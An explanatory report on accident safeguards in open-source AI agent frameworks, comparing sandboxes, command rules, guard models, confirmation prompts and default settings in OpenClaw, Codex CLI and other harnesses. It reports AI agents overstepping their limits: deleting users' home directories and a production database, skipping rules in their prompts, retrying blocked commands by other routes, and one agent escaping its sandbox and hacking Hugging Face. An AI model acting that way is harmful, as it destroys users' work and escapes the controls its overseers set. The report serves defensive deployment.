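# Accident safeguards in open-source AI agent frameworks: what they do, how often they are on by default, and how often they are switched off

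## How a self-hosted agent acts, and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program, called the harness, that carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as editing a file, running a command or fetching a web page. Codex CLI, OpenClaw and OpenHands are harnesses whose source code is public. An agent framework is a library or product for building or running agents. Many people connect their harness to a hosted model, which a company (the provider) runs on its own servers and sells access to. Others download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it on hardware they control. The model is then self-hosted, and the deployer is whoever installs and configures the agent around it.

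Agents sometimes destroy files by mistake. With a self-hosted model, the deployer has to rely on the safeguards in the agent framework: sandboxes, rules about commands, human confirmation, limits on steps and spending, and guard models that check the agent's actions. Frameworks differ in which safeguards they enable by default, and users turn some off because they slow the work down.

### The agent loop

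Nearly all harnesses work in the same cycle. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it for Codex CLI, OpenAI's open-source coding agent:

1. The user types a task. The harness builds a prompt from it, adding standing instructions and a list of the tools the model may use.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model, and the model generates a response.
3. The response is either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something.
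4. If it is a tool call, the harness executes it and appends the result to the prompt.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

The model only produces text. No file is affected until the harness acts on that text in step 4, so most safeguards sit just before or around that step. The cycle ends on its own only when the model sends its final message. An agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then, Bolin notes, and few people will watch them all.

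The deployer can configure Codex to send its prompts to any server that offers the same interface, including one on their own computer. The loop is therefore the same for hosted and self-hosted models.

### Why shell commands matter most

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of tools that a harness offers the model for working with files. Built-in tools each do one fixed thing, such as reading a file or searching a folder. The harness's own code does the work, so it can check the path every time and refuse the operation. The shell tool takes a shell command, a line of text that the operating system executes, and the agent can use it to start almost any program on the machine.

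Those programs run with the user's rights, so a command issued by the agent can delete a folder of photographs or publish code with a saved password if the user can. The harness can read the command's text but cannot reliably determine what the command will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. A path rule on the built-in tools does not help, because the shell command does not pass through them.

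Agents can't easily work without the shell, because compiling a program or running its tests means starting other programs. Bolin (2026) writes in *Codex サンドボックスの内部* ("Inside the Codex sandbox") that running commands on the user's computer is one of the things Codex does most often.

### What a provider can do, and a self-hoster cannot count on

A hosted model receives every prompt on the provider's servers, in step 2 of the loop, so the provider can screen requests and refuse some of them, cap how many an account sends, or suspend the account. It can also respond after an accident, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when it looked into reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. According to a statement by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, the model had tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, and then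 deleted the home directory by "honest mistake" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). This happened mostly in full access mode, with no sandbox and no automatic review. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* lists the company's response: a change to the model's standing instructions, more guidance towards safer permission settings, and additional safeguards.

When the model is self-hosted, the server in step 2 belongs to the deployer. No other company receives the prompts, so no other company can refuse one or cut off a session that has gone wrong. The model may still decline some requests because its developer trained it to. A usage cap on a hosted account will end a session that is stuck in a loop, whereas a self-hosted model keeps answering for as long as the machine is on. The deployer can get fixes to an open-source harness by installing updates, but gets fixes to the model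 only if its developer publishes a new version and the deployer downloads it.

For accidents, this loss is probably smaller than it sounds. A provider has little reason to refuse a request to clean up some folders, because it looks like ordinary work. GPT-5.6 was a hosted model, and the files were still deleted. Losing the safety checks that providers build into their own products may matter more. Claude Code and Codex can both use additional AI checks to judge whether an action is safe, and the software developer Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, says these appear to work well. But they are features of those products, so a self-hosted agent may not have them. Willison adds that the lighter models people run locally are more prone to mistakes.

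### Accidents, attacks and misuse

An accident is harm that nobody intended. In an attack, an outsider causes harm on purpose, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent will read (prompt injection). In misuse, the deployer tells the agent to do something harmful. The same deletion command could occur in any of these cases, and a sandbox would treat it the same way each time.

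Whether a safeguard is good enough depends on whether it is meant to stop accidents or attacks. A list of forbidden commands would barely delay an attacker, who will look for one the list omits, but it might still catch a fair number of slips, such as those made when a model confuses two paths. Even accidental harm can get past the list, because a model whose command is refused will sometimes try another way to finish its task, without anyone intending harm.

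Public reports suggest that model error is a more common problem than prompt injection. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file misuse and traced 130 to a wrong action by the model and 21 to prompt injection. These counts include only what people chose to publish, so they are weak evidence of how often either happens.

### The five safeguards

Each of the five acts at a particular point in the loop.

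| Safeguard | Where it sits | What it inspects | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command rules: an allow-list of commands that run without asking, a deny-list of commands the harness always refuses | Between the tool call and its execution | The text of the command | Before the action |
| Guard model: a second model that judges the proposed action | Between the tool call and its execution | The proposed action, plus as much of the conversation as the harness passes on | Before the action |
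| Confirmation prompt: a pause in which a person approves or rejects one action | Between the tool call and its execution | What the harness displays, usually the command | Before the action |
| Sandbox: an enforced boundary on the files, network and processes that commands can reach | Around the execution | Each access that the running command attempts | During the action |
| Step limit, or a similar limit on time or spending | Around the loop as a whole | A running total | Usually after one action and before the next |

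None of the five brings back a deleted file. That takes a backup, which Techzine recommends to anyone who gives an agent generous permissions.

Harnesses combine these safeguards, and the combination affects which actions each one checks. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a page of the Codex documentation, Codex in its default mode asks for approval only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox. Actions the sandbox permits run without extra review. This saves the user many prompts, but it also means that neither a person nor a reviewing model checks a harmful command before it runs if all its effects stay inside the sandbox.

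### One deletion, five safeguards

Suppose that Ana keeps a project in `/home/ana/shop` and asks her agent to clear the build folder, `/home/ana/shop/build`, where the compiler leaves its output. The project's settings file stores the location of that folder in a variable called OUT. An hour earlier the agent edited the file and, by mistake, left OUT pointing to `/home/ana`, Ana's home directory. The model now requests this command:

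`. ./settings.sh; rm -rf "$OUT"`

The first half loads the settings. The second half deletes the folder that OUT names, with everything in it, and asks no questions.

**Command rules.** The harness compares the command's text with its patterns. A deny-list entry against deleting the home directory does not match, because that directory does not appear in the text. An entry against every `rm -rf` does match and saves Ana's files, but it would also have blocked the correct version of the command. Blocking a harmless action is called a false block. With an allow-list, the result depends on how the harness handles unlisted commands. OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent, has two settings for this. One blocks all commands on the host machine, permits only listed ones, or permits everything. The other sets whether a person is prompted never, only when a command matches nothing on the list, or always.

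**Guard model.** The guard model receives the proposed command and perhaps Ana's request. Ana asked for a folder to be deleted, and the command deletes a folder specified by a variable whose name suggests build output. With only this information, the guard model would reasonably approve the command. It could catch the error if the harness also passed on the earlier edit to the settings file and the guard model connected that edit to the command, but this can't be relied on.

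**Confirmation prompt.** Ana reads the same line of text and sees the deletion she expects. Zhong and colleagues found that approval prompts show commands but not their effects on files, so Ana would have to open the settings file and look up OUT to catch the mistake. If she has already answered thirty prompts today, approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without reading, makes her even less likely to check.

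**Sandbox.** However the command is worded, the operating system works out the real path while the command runs and applies the sandbox's boundary to that path. If the sandbox permits changes only inside `/home/ana/shop`, attempts to delete Ana's photographs and letters fail with an error. The command still deletes the contents of the project, including any work Ana has not saved elsewhere, because the project is in the home directory and the agent has permission to change it. When the sandbox blocks part of a command, some harnesses offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox, as Zhong and colleagues describe. Ana's other files then depend on how she answers that one prompt.

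**Step limit.** A limit of fifty or two hundred steps doesn't prevent the deletion, which is a single tool call. A time limit on individual commands, which Codex's shell tool accepts, might stop a long deletion partway. Limits can also affect what an agent does next. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent mistook the home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an error.

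Ana is invented, but similar accidents have happened. In the GPT-5.6 deletions and the loss described in Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the target also depended on a variable. In other cases, the target was written out in the command. Willison (2025) quotes a command from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that listed three project folders for deletion and then `~/`, the usual shorthand for the home directory. It erased most of a user's Mac. A simple deny-list pattern or an attentive reader could have caught that command. Zhong and colleagues describe a trickier case, in which an agent tried to delete a file actually named "~" and the shell read the name as the home directory.

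The three safeguards that act before a command runs work best when the command shows what it will affect. The sandbox doesn't depend on that, which seems the best reason to set it up first. OpenClaw warns in its security documentation that its approval checks do not capture everything a command may load and run. It likewise advises deployers who want a strong boundary to use sandboxing and isolate the host machine.

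### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a safeguard

Ana might have begun her session by typing "ask me before deleting anything". Many deployers write such rules into a file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the harness adds to the prompt. A confirmation prompt makes the harness hold the tool call until a person answers, whereas an instruction like Ana's relies on the model to ask a question instead of producing the tool call. If the model produces the tool call anyway, nothing in the loop detects it, and step 4 goes ahead.

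Wang, Li and Tian point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) that such a file works only if the model complies with it, which they consider no better than asking the agent to promise to behave. They contrast it with a rule that permits reading only within one folder. Software can check every access against that rule and get the same result each time.

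Instructions fail mainly when the model doesn't follow a rule in its prompt or when the rule is no longer there. Zhong and colleagues counted 38 reports of the first kind, including one in which the agent wrote that it gets absorbed in the problem and will "skip the step of checking the rules", and 28 of the second. A rule can disappear when a long session fills the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Bolin describes how Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing it with a shorter list of items meant to represent it, and an instruction typed three hours earlier may be lost. A better model might follow more of the rules in its prompt, but it can't follow one that has been removed.

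Instructions are still worth writing, because they can express things that no pattern can, such as "leave last year's invoices alone", and a model that usually follows them will have fewer accidents. But they can't block an action when the model ignores them. OpenClaw has both instructions and enforced controls. According to the third-party guide claw-stack, AGENTS.md describes how the agent should behave, while the tool policy in the configuration file blocks a forbidden tool whatever AGENTS.md contains. A guard model falls between the two. The harness withholds any action the guard model rejects, but the rejection depends on a model's judgment.

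Software enforcement covers only the tools to which the harness applies it. Codex's sandbox confines the shell tool that Codex provides, but not tools from MCP servers, which are add-on programs that connect a harness to other services. Bolin writes that those tools are responsible for their own guardrails. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, but not the agent's built-in file tools or MCP servers, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. If Ana's agent had deleted the folder through an add-on file manager, neither sandbox would have applied.

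## Finding out what is switched on by default

If Ana installed her harness and changed no settings, its defaults determine which safeguards are on. By default, Codex CLI would run her deletion inside a sandbox. OpenClaw would run it directly on her machine without asking, and could delete anything she has permission to delete.

Finding out a product's defaults takes some effort, because developers change them between versions and one product may treat commands differently depending on where they run. Published comparisons can also mislead, because some count the safeguards a product offers, whether or not they are on by default.

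### Eight open-source products

The table below covers five harnesses and three libraries. The harnesses are OpenClaw and the coding agents Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, OpenCode, and Aider. The libraries, which developers use to build their own agents, are LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), CrewAI, and Microsoft Agent Framework, the successor to AutoGen.

The OpenClaw row comes from two pages of OpenClaw's current documentation, *Exec approvals* and *The trust boundary*. *Exec approvals* mentions a change introduced in version 2026.8.1, so it describes that version or a later one. The rows for Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode come from Zhong and colleagues' study of file misuse, which compared the three. The remaining rows come from Wang and colleagues' survey of agent products as of April 2026.

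| Product | Source and date | Sandbox | Command rules | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | OpenClaw, version 2026.8.1 or later | Off | Off: any command may run on the host machine | Off |
| Codex CLI | Zhong and colleagues, 2026; Wang and colleagues, April 2026 | On, with an offer to rerun failed commands outside it | On: 120 rules | On for commands that need to leave the sandbox |
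| Gemini CLI | Zhong and colleagues, 2026 | Off, available | On: 75 rules | On for writing files |
| OpenCode | Zhong and colleagues, 2026 | None | On: 10 rules | On for files outside the project |
| Aider | Wang and colleagues, April 2026 | None | None recorded | None recorded |
| LangChain and LangGraph | Wang and colleagues, April 2026 | None recorded | Left to the developer | Left to the developer |
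| CrewAI | Wang and colleagues, April 2026 | None recorded | Left to the developer | None recorded |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Wang and colleagues, April 2026 | None recorded | Left to the developer | Left to the developer |

"None recorded" means the survey lists no such mechanism for the product. Wang and colleagues worked from public material such as documentation and engineering blogs, and they caution that a product may contain undisclosed mechanisms.

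Of the eight agents, only Codex CLI has a sandbox on by default. Three of them, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, come with command rules and ask for confirmation in at least some situations. The sample was hand-picked and leaves out OpenHands, Cline, Goose and smolagents, so one in eight is not an estimate of how many open-source agents have a sandbox on by default.

When an agent is built with a library, the safeguards it has on by default can depend on its developer. LangChain provides a function, `interrupt()`, that pauses the agent until a person decides, but the agent pauses only if the developer has added that call. Someone who downloads an agent made with LangChain therefore has to find out what its developer added, because LangChain's documentation doesn't cover that.

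Neither study has a category for limits on steps or spending. OpenClaw's loop detector, which watches for repeated tool calls, is off by default. A narrower check is on by default, and it ends the run if the agent keeps making the same call with the same arguments and getting the same result after the harness has compacted a long conversation. OpenClaw also has a guard model that reviews commands that match nothing on the allow-list. The deployer has to opt in to it, according to the project's blog post *Safer Than YOLO*.

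### Six harnesses side by side

Zhong and colleagues examined six harnesses, the three in the table above and three others. For each, they recorded what the built-in file tools are allowed to do by default, how many rules for shell commands the harness ships with, and whether it has a sandbox.

| Harness | Open source | Files in the project | Files outside the project | Rules for shell commands | Sandbox |
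|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Yes | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses writing | 120 | On, with fallback |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Asks before writing | Refuses | 75 | Opt-in |
| OpenCode | Yes | Allows | Asks | 10 | None |
| Claude Code | No | Asks before writing | Asks | About 150 | Opt-in |
| Cursor | No | Allows | Allows | None | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Partly (the chat extension) | Asks before writing | Refuses | 122 | Opt-in |

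"Fallback" here is the offer to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox.

The three open-source harnesses each handle sandboxing differently, and none is the strictest in every column. Codex CLI sandboxes shell commands by default but edits project files without asking. Gemini CLI asks before editing and refuses to touch anything outside the project, but its sandbox is off unless the user turns it on.

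In Codex CLI, the sandbox confines the deletion in Ana's command to her project unless she agrees to rerun the command outside the sandbox. Gemini CLI asks her first, and if she approves, nothing confines the command. OpenCode has no sandbox either, so the result depends on whether one of its ten rules matches the command's text.

The two columns about files apply only to the built-in tools, not to the shell, so Gemini CLI's block on accessing files outside the project is weaker than it looks in the table. Zhong and colleagues found that this gap between built-in tools and the shell played a part in 77 of 290 reports.

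The number of rules is a poor guide to strictness. A rule may refuse a command, send it to the user, or let it through so that the user gets fewer prompts. A harness with 120 rules could therefore prompt the user less often than one with ten. A deployer also can't easily review the defaults by reading them, because the rules in Codex CLI take up about 4,700 lines of code, and even OpenCode's ten take up about 800.

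Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor all let the agent write anywhere in the project without asking. Zhong and colleagues link this kind of permission to reports of agents that overwrote credential files, changed the editor's security settings or discarded uncommitted work. Most developers would probably still allow this, because a coding agent that asks before every edit is tiresome to use.

### What a survey of 21 products counted

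Wang and colleagues looked at a broader group of 21 widely used coding, computer-use and enterprise agents, many of them commercial. They found that 16 let the user set the agent's scope, meaning the folders, tools, networks or other resources it can reach. Fifteen have runtime approval, which includes confirmation prompts, and 14 have policy rules.

Wang and colleagues counted a product if it ships at least one mechanism of that kind, whether on or off, so these figures don't show what is on by default. They are easy to misread that way, especially since the paper calls the three mechanisms the "*default* security architecture" of products such as Claude Code and Codex. OpenClaw counts as having runtime approval, although a new installation shows no approval prompts. LangChain counts because a developer can add a pause.

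The figure of 14 also looks too high. The paper's table of policy mechanisms has 14 rows for production systems, but three are for Claude Code and two are for Cursor, so it names only 11 products. The appendix describes the same 14 as "production policy layers", and by the paper's count, five of them are only instructions to the model, such as a CLAUDE.md file. The number of products with policy rules that software enforces must therefore be well below 14.

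More useful for this purpose is the survey's classification of what each product does before the user configures anything. It has four classes:

- Open: the agent may do anything until the user restricts it. The examples are Aider, GitHub's Copilot CLI in its YOLO mode, and Cursor with Auto-Run.
- Partial: common actions go ahead and dangerous ones need approval, as in Claude Code and in Cursor's ordinary mode.
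- Closed: the agent may do little until the user permits more. Codex, Gemini CLI and Copilot CLI (which asks the user to trust each directory) are the examples.
- Tiered: different layers of the product have different defaults. Wang and colleagues put OpenClaw here, along with Amazon's Bedrock.

Copilot CLI and Cursor each appear twice because users have to turn on YOLO mode and Auto-Run. Of the three examples of an open default, only Aider's lack of a sandbox applies without the user changing any settings.

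The class "closed" also covers different protections. It includes Codex because its sandbox restricts writing to the project and blocks network access, and Gemini CLI because its default mode asks before acting. Zhong and colleagues found that Gemini CLI's sandbox is opt-in. If the model gets a path wrong and the user approves the command, Codex's default would still limit the damage, but Gemini CLI's wouldn't. A deployer concerned about accidents should therefore look up the individual safeguards rather than rely on the class.

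Wang and colleagues report that none of the 21 products in their survey uses what they call intent anchoring, in which the system checks each action against the user's request. Some real products do have guard models, however. *Safer Than YOLO* describes one in OpenClaw and another, called Guardian, in Codex. OpenClaw's reviewer receives the command, its arguments, the working directory and some technical details. The user's request is not on that list, so the reviewer falls outside the survey's category.

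### Why the sources disagree about OpenClaw

According to Wang and colleagues, OpenClaw denies actions by default at the agent level but allows the tools inside its sandbox. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* says that commands on the host machine run without approval prompts by default, and describes this as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". Both descriptions have some basis, and they differ because they refer to different versions and layers of OpenClaw.

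An earlier commit to OpenClaw, *fix: default exec security to allowlist*, made an allow-list the default for commands on the host, with a prompt for any command not on the list. Version 2026.4.2 changed the default to what the release notes call "YOLO mode", with full permission and no prompts (OpenClaw, 2026). The documentation shipped with version 2026.5.7 lists the same defaults, as does the current documentation.

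The survey by Wang and colleagues is dated April 2026, the month of that release, but for OpenClaw it cites a March 2026 security analysis by Shan and colleagues, which predates the change. Even before the change, "deny" would not have been accurate for commands on the host, because those on the allow-list ran and others led to a prompt.

The rest of the disagreement arises because the default depends on where execution happens. In both the earlier commit and the current documentation, the default is "deny" in a sandbox and a looser value on the host. This fits the survey's description of a sandboxed agent quite well. But sandboxing is itself off by default, according to both the documentation for OpenClaw 2026.6.9 and OpenClaw's current *Configuration*. Someone who installs OpenClaw today and changes nothing therefore gets the looser host default.

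The examples in the documentation make this mistake easy. *Exec approvals* shows a sample policy with a block named "defaults", which sets the security level to "deny" and turns on prompts for commands that are not on the list. These are example settings, and the product's own defaults, "full" and "off", appear further down the page. Similarly, the sample in *Configuration* turns sandboxing on for some sessions, and only a comment beside it shows that the default is off.

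The release shows how a default can change without a deployer noticing. The notes for 2026.4.2 list two relocated configuration settings under breaking changes, but the switch to running without prompts is a single line further down, among the ordinary changes. An installation whose owner had never set a policy would presumably have stopped prompting for approval after the update. If the host had a stricter policy saved, that policy should have continued to apply, because OpenClaw generally uses the stricter of the two.

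### The case for running without prompts

OpenClaw's maintainers defend the default on the grounds that they design the product as a personal assistant for one trusted operator, or for a small team whose members trust each other. The gateway, the central program that holds the agent's connections and credentials, forms a single trust boundary. Anyone allowed to give the agent tasks already has authority over the machine, so in their view a confirmation prompt would only ask owners to confirm their own wishes.

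The post *Safer Than YOLO* describes asking a person about every unlisted command as "noisy for busy agents", and says that running without prompts suits trusted automation and agents that already run inside an external sandbox. It also commits the project to protecting people "without taking away operator choice". Deployers who want tighter restrictions can use OpenClaw's published hardened configuration, which refuses all host commands, or the software's ready-made policies, which are stricter than the default.

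This argument applies much better to attacks than to accidents. It is about who may instruct the agent, which nobody doubts in Ana's case. She is a trusted operator who asked for a deletion, and the agent deleted the wrong folder. *Exec approvals* itself lists reducing "accidental execution risk" among the things approvals do, so the maintainers have given up a protection against accidents because they trust the operator.

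OpenClaw's *Security* page has the same limitation. It describes the product's defaults as "conservative" and tells readers they are "in good shape" if they keep them. The defaults it lists govern access to the agent. The gateway accepts connections only from the same machine, strangers who write to the agent mostly receive a pairing code, and group chats need to be on an allow-list. These are sensible measures against outsiders, but none of them affects how the agent handles commands that result from its owner's requests.

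The project's own documents are also in some tension with its default. The older security page advises deployers to "Start with the smallest access that still works" and widen it later, but host commands have the widest access by default. *Safer Than YOLO* concedes that running without prompts is "too blunt as the only good answer for everyday use". The maintainers say they may make the guard model the default for more users if it proves useful, but are not changing the default for now.

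The friction argument is the stronger of the two. If people respond to constant prompts by approving everything or switching prompts off, a strict default provides less safety than it appears to. That would justify fewer prompts, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the sandbox off, since the sandbox is what lets Codex CLI run most commands without asking. A sandbox also causes friction when it blocks legitimate work, which probably happens more often to a personal assistant that handles mail, calendars and files across the machine than to a coding agent.

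### Whether open defaults lie behind the accidents

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, write that default-open behaviour "is the source of every public incident in our corpus". The incident they name happened in July 2025, when Replit Agent, a coding agent hosted by the company Replit, deleted a production database.

Their own paper gives three accounts of that incident. The passage on defaults uses it as an example of a default-open system. An earlier passage attributes it to an overly broad sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production resources during a development task. A later one uses it as an example of permissions that accumulate as a user keeps approving more. These accounts may be compatible, but only the first is about a default, and the remedies differ. Changing the default wouldn't help much if the problem was that permissions grew during use.

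Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports from 13 harnesses, which allow a rough test on a larger set. The most reports concern Claude Code (97), followed by Codex (61), Cursor (37), Gemini (32) and Copilot (28). Wang and colleagues class the defaults of Claude Code and Cursor as partial and those of Codex and Gemini CLI as closed. Those four harnesses account for 227 of the reports.

Users switching approvals off could explain some of those cases, but not all of them. Zhong and colleagues found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports. Of the 290, 158 are incidents with confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attack paths or flaws that had not yet hurt anyone. At most 63 of the 158 incidents can come from harnesses other than the four, so at least 95 come from the four. Even if all 80 reports of automatic approval were among those 95, 15 incidents would remain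 in harnesses with partial or closed defaults where Zhong and colleagues did not record automatic approval as a cause. The true number is probably a good deal higher, because this calculation makes the most favourable assumption for the claim at each step.

Asking the user for approval doesn't reliably prevent harm either. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports in which a prompt told the user too little to make a sound decision. The defaults also allow some harmful actions without approval, such as unwanted changes to project files in Codex CLI.

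So the claim is wrong as a general statement, although it could be true of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected. Running without approval is still a common factor in reported misuse, contributing to 80 of 290 reports (28%). In most of those 80, the user had chosen to enable YOLO mode, but OpenClaw now behaves the same way by default.

Neither study can show how much an open default raises the risk, because that would take accident rates, and nobody has published how many hours people spend with each harness. Claude Code has more reports than Codex, which may only mean that it has more users or that its users are more inclined to file complaints on GitHub, the source of 205 of the 290 reports. A default that exposes the whole home directory to every mistake seems hard to justify for a self-hosted model, particularly if smaller local models make more mistakes. But that judgment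 is based on how the safeguards work, and no measured difference between products supports it.

### Checking an installation

Because defaults change, a deployer can use tables like the ones above only as a guide to what to look for. Whether a safeguard is on depends on the installed version, the saved configuration and any policy on the host machine.

OpenClaw has commands that show which safeguards are active. `openclaw exec-policy show` prints the command policies and shows why a tool is unavailable. `openclaw approvals get` shows the policy requested in the configuration, any policy set on the host, and the result of combining them. `openclaw sandbox explain` shows where commands will run. `openclaw security audit` checks more broadly for risky settings, and it gives a broad warning about full permission for host commands, even though that is the default.

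The audit also checks for safeguards that a deployer has configured but not activated. For example, a configuration file may contain detailed settings for the sandbox's containers, which have no effect while sandbox mode is off. Another case arises from a changed default. Older versions of OpenClaw ran commands in the sandbox by default. The default is now "auto", which uses a sandbox if one is available and the host machine if not, so a deployer who remembers the old behaviour may believe that commands are still confined. Setting the sandbox explicitly as the place of execution is safer in this respect, because OpenClaw then refuses to run a command if no sandbox exists.

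A deployer can replace the default with OpenClaw's "cautious" policy by stopping the gateway and then running `openclaw exec-policy preset cautious`. This policy permits commands on the allow-list, requires approval for all others, and blocks them if nobody is available to approve them. It restores roughly the behaviour that host commands had before version 2026.4.2, but it doesn't turn on the sandbox, which has its own setting.

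Displayed settings are still only indirect evidence of how a harness will behave. OpenClaw warns that its preview of available tools does not guarantee how a command will behave, and advises deployers to check with an actual run. The same precaution makes sense for any harness. A deployer can ask the agent to create an empty file outside the project and see whether the harness blocks the attempt, asks for approval or allows it. The test is worth repeating after each update.

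## Confining the agent in a sandbox

A deployer who finds the sandbox off has to choose what kind of sandbox to use and what the agent can access from inside it. Published comparisons mostly cover the kind of sandbox. For accidents, access usually matters more, because a mistaken command can destroy anything the agent can write to, even in the strongest sandbox.

### Four kinds of sandbox

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the kernel, the core of the operating system, they share with the rest of the machine. Programs must make a system call to the kernel to open a file or connect to a network.

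The lightest sandboxes are restrictions that the kernel places on an ordinary program. With Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, the harness gives up access to all but a few folders just before it starts a command, and any program the command starts inherits the restriction. Bubblewrap, also for Linux, builds a private view of the file system that contains only the folders the harness passes in. Seatbelt, on macOS, checks the program's requests against a written policy. With all three, the agent can usually use the compilers and libraries already on the machine.

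A container, which most people run with Docker, has its own process list, network and files, with the files coming from a prepared image. Commands inside the container can't reach a folder on the host unless the deployer mounts it, which makes it available at a path inside the container. The commands still use the host's kernel, so a kernel bug affects every container on the machine (*Tracekit Box*, 2026).

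gVisor adds a program between the container and the host's kernel. It intercepts the container's system calls and filters what reaches the host. In the healthcare system that *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes, this added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads about 20 to 40% more costly. That hardly mattered there, because the agents spent most of their time waiting for the model. A coding agent that compiles large projects might notice it more. GPUs can also be a problem: the guide in Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* notes that gVisor on Google's clusters doesn't support them.

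A virtual machine runs its own kernel on virtual hardware. Agent products tend to use microVMs, which have a cut-down kernel and few devices so that they start quickly. For example, Docker Sandboxes, a free product, gives each agent a microVM with a separate copy of Docker inside.

Wang and Zheng (2026) compare start-up times for the four kinds in *Sandlock*. Sandlock is their own sandbox, built on Landlock. They ran speed tests only on Sandlock and Docker, so the other times below are rough.

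| Kind | Separate from the host | Shared with the host | Start-up | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel restrictions | Access to most files, and often the network | Kernel, installed programs | About 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (Bubblewrap) | A list of the folders each tool needs |
| Container | Files, processes, network | Kernel, mounted folders | About 300 ms | Docker, and an image with the project's tools |
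| gVisor | As for a container, with filtered system calls | Host kernel behind the filter, mounted folders | About 200 ms | As for a container, plus gVisor; some build tools may not work |
| MicroVM | Files, processes, network, kernel | Hardware, mounted folders | About 100 ms | Hardware virtualisation, an image, and memory and disk space for each machine |

Start-up time matters most when every command gets a fresh sandbox, since an agent may run dozens of commands a minute. OpenClaw keeps one container per agent by default, so most commands don't wait for a new one. Containers can also slow programs down while they run. In Wang and Zheng's test, the database server Redis reached about 76% of its normal throughput in Docker, while Sandlock made no measurable difference.

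This order of strength comes from security research on programs that attack the kernel. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) ranks microVMs above containers but does not rank Seatbelt against them, because that comparison depends on the threat. A mistaken deletion doesn't attack the kernel, so all four kinds of sandbox would stop it equally well if they exposed the same folders.

A capable agent can break out of a sandbox without anyone intending harm. Prasakis cites an OpenAI agent that found and exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to leave its sandbox, then inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such escapes are probably rare with the smaller models that most people can run at home. For those models, a simple sandbox that stays on seems better than a strong one that the deployer soon turns off.

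### Folders, network, credentials and limits

The folders mounted into a sandbox largely determine what an accident can reach. The coding agent OpenHands runs in a Docker container by default. The command `openhands serve --mount-cwd` mounts the current folder, and the variable `SANDBOX_VOLUMES` can mount others in the form `host_path:container_path:mode`, where the mode is `rw` (read-write) or `ro` (read-only). OpenHands' *Docker Sandbox* warns that the agent can modify anything mounted read-write into its workspace. In OpenHands' older documentation, read-write is the default mode, so it is safest to add `:ro` for reference material.

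OpenClaw runs the agent's tools in a container and keeps its gateway on the host. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the setting `workspaceAccess` controls access to the agent's main folder. With `none`, the default, the tools get a separate workspace and can't reach the main folder. With `ro` they can read it, and with `rw` they can also change it. Deployers can mount other folders individually, but OpenClaw blocks system folders and common credential folders such as `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`. According to OpenClaw's *Multiple folders for one agent*, a read-only mount applies to every process in the container, whereas path rules on built-in tools cover only those tools.

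Giving the agent a copy of a project protects the original better than a read-write mount does. Docker Sandboxes has a clone mode, in which the user's Git repository is read-only and the agent works on a private clone. The agent's changes reach the host only when the user fetches them. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the agent can still read everything in the original folder, including files that Git ignores, such as `.env`, where developers often keep passwords. OpenClaw can also run the tools on another computer over SSH. It copies the workspace there once and doesn't automatically copy changes back. The command `openclaw sandbox recreate` deletes the remote copy, so the deployer loses any work that hasn't been retrieved first.

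The safest setting is no network access, which is the default for OpenClaw's Docker sandbox. If the agent needs some connections, the deployer can often limit them to named destinations. Docker Sandboxes does this for outgoing connections with a proxy on the host machine.

A self-hosted model is harder to reach if the whole harness runs inside the sandbox. The model server usually listens on the host at `localhost`, but inside the sandbox `localhost` means the sandbox itself. Docker's guide to running OpenClaw with a local model in Docker Sandboxes solves this by allowing the connection to the model server and adding a bridge script of about 20 lines. OpenClaw's own sandbox avoids the problem because only the tools run in the container.

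Deployers must decide separately which credentials the agent can use. OpenClaw doesn't pass the host's environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys, into the sandbox, so the deployer has to add any that a task requires. Docker Sandboxes can keep the keys for AI services outside the sandbox. According to Docker's *Architecture*, the agent sends its request with a placeholder, which the proxy on the host replaces with the real key. This prevents the agent from leaking the key, but its requests still have the key's full authority. Docker Sandboxes also forwards SSH authentication by default, so if network policy allows the connection, an agent could overwrite a remote repository by mistake without access to the private key.

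Limits on memory and the number of processes keep a runaway build from using up the machine's resources. This matters more when the model runs on the same machine and needs much of its memory. Sandlock ends a process that requests too much memory and refuses to start processes beyond a set number. Both limits worked in tests by Wang and Zheng, who consider them sufficient against accidental overuse but recommend cgroups, the kernel's own resource limits, against deliberate exhaustion. Deployers can also set resource limits in OpenClaw's Docker sandbox, according to OpenClaw's *Agent sandbox*.

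### One mount table, four accidents

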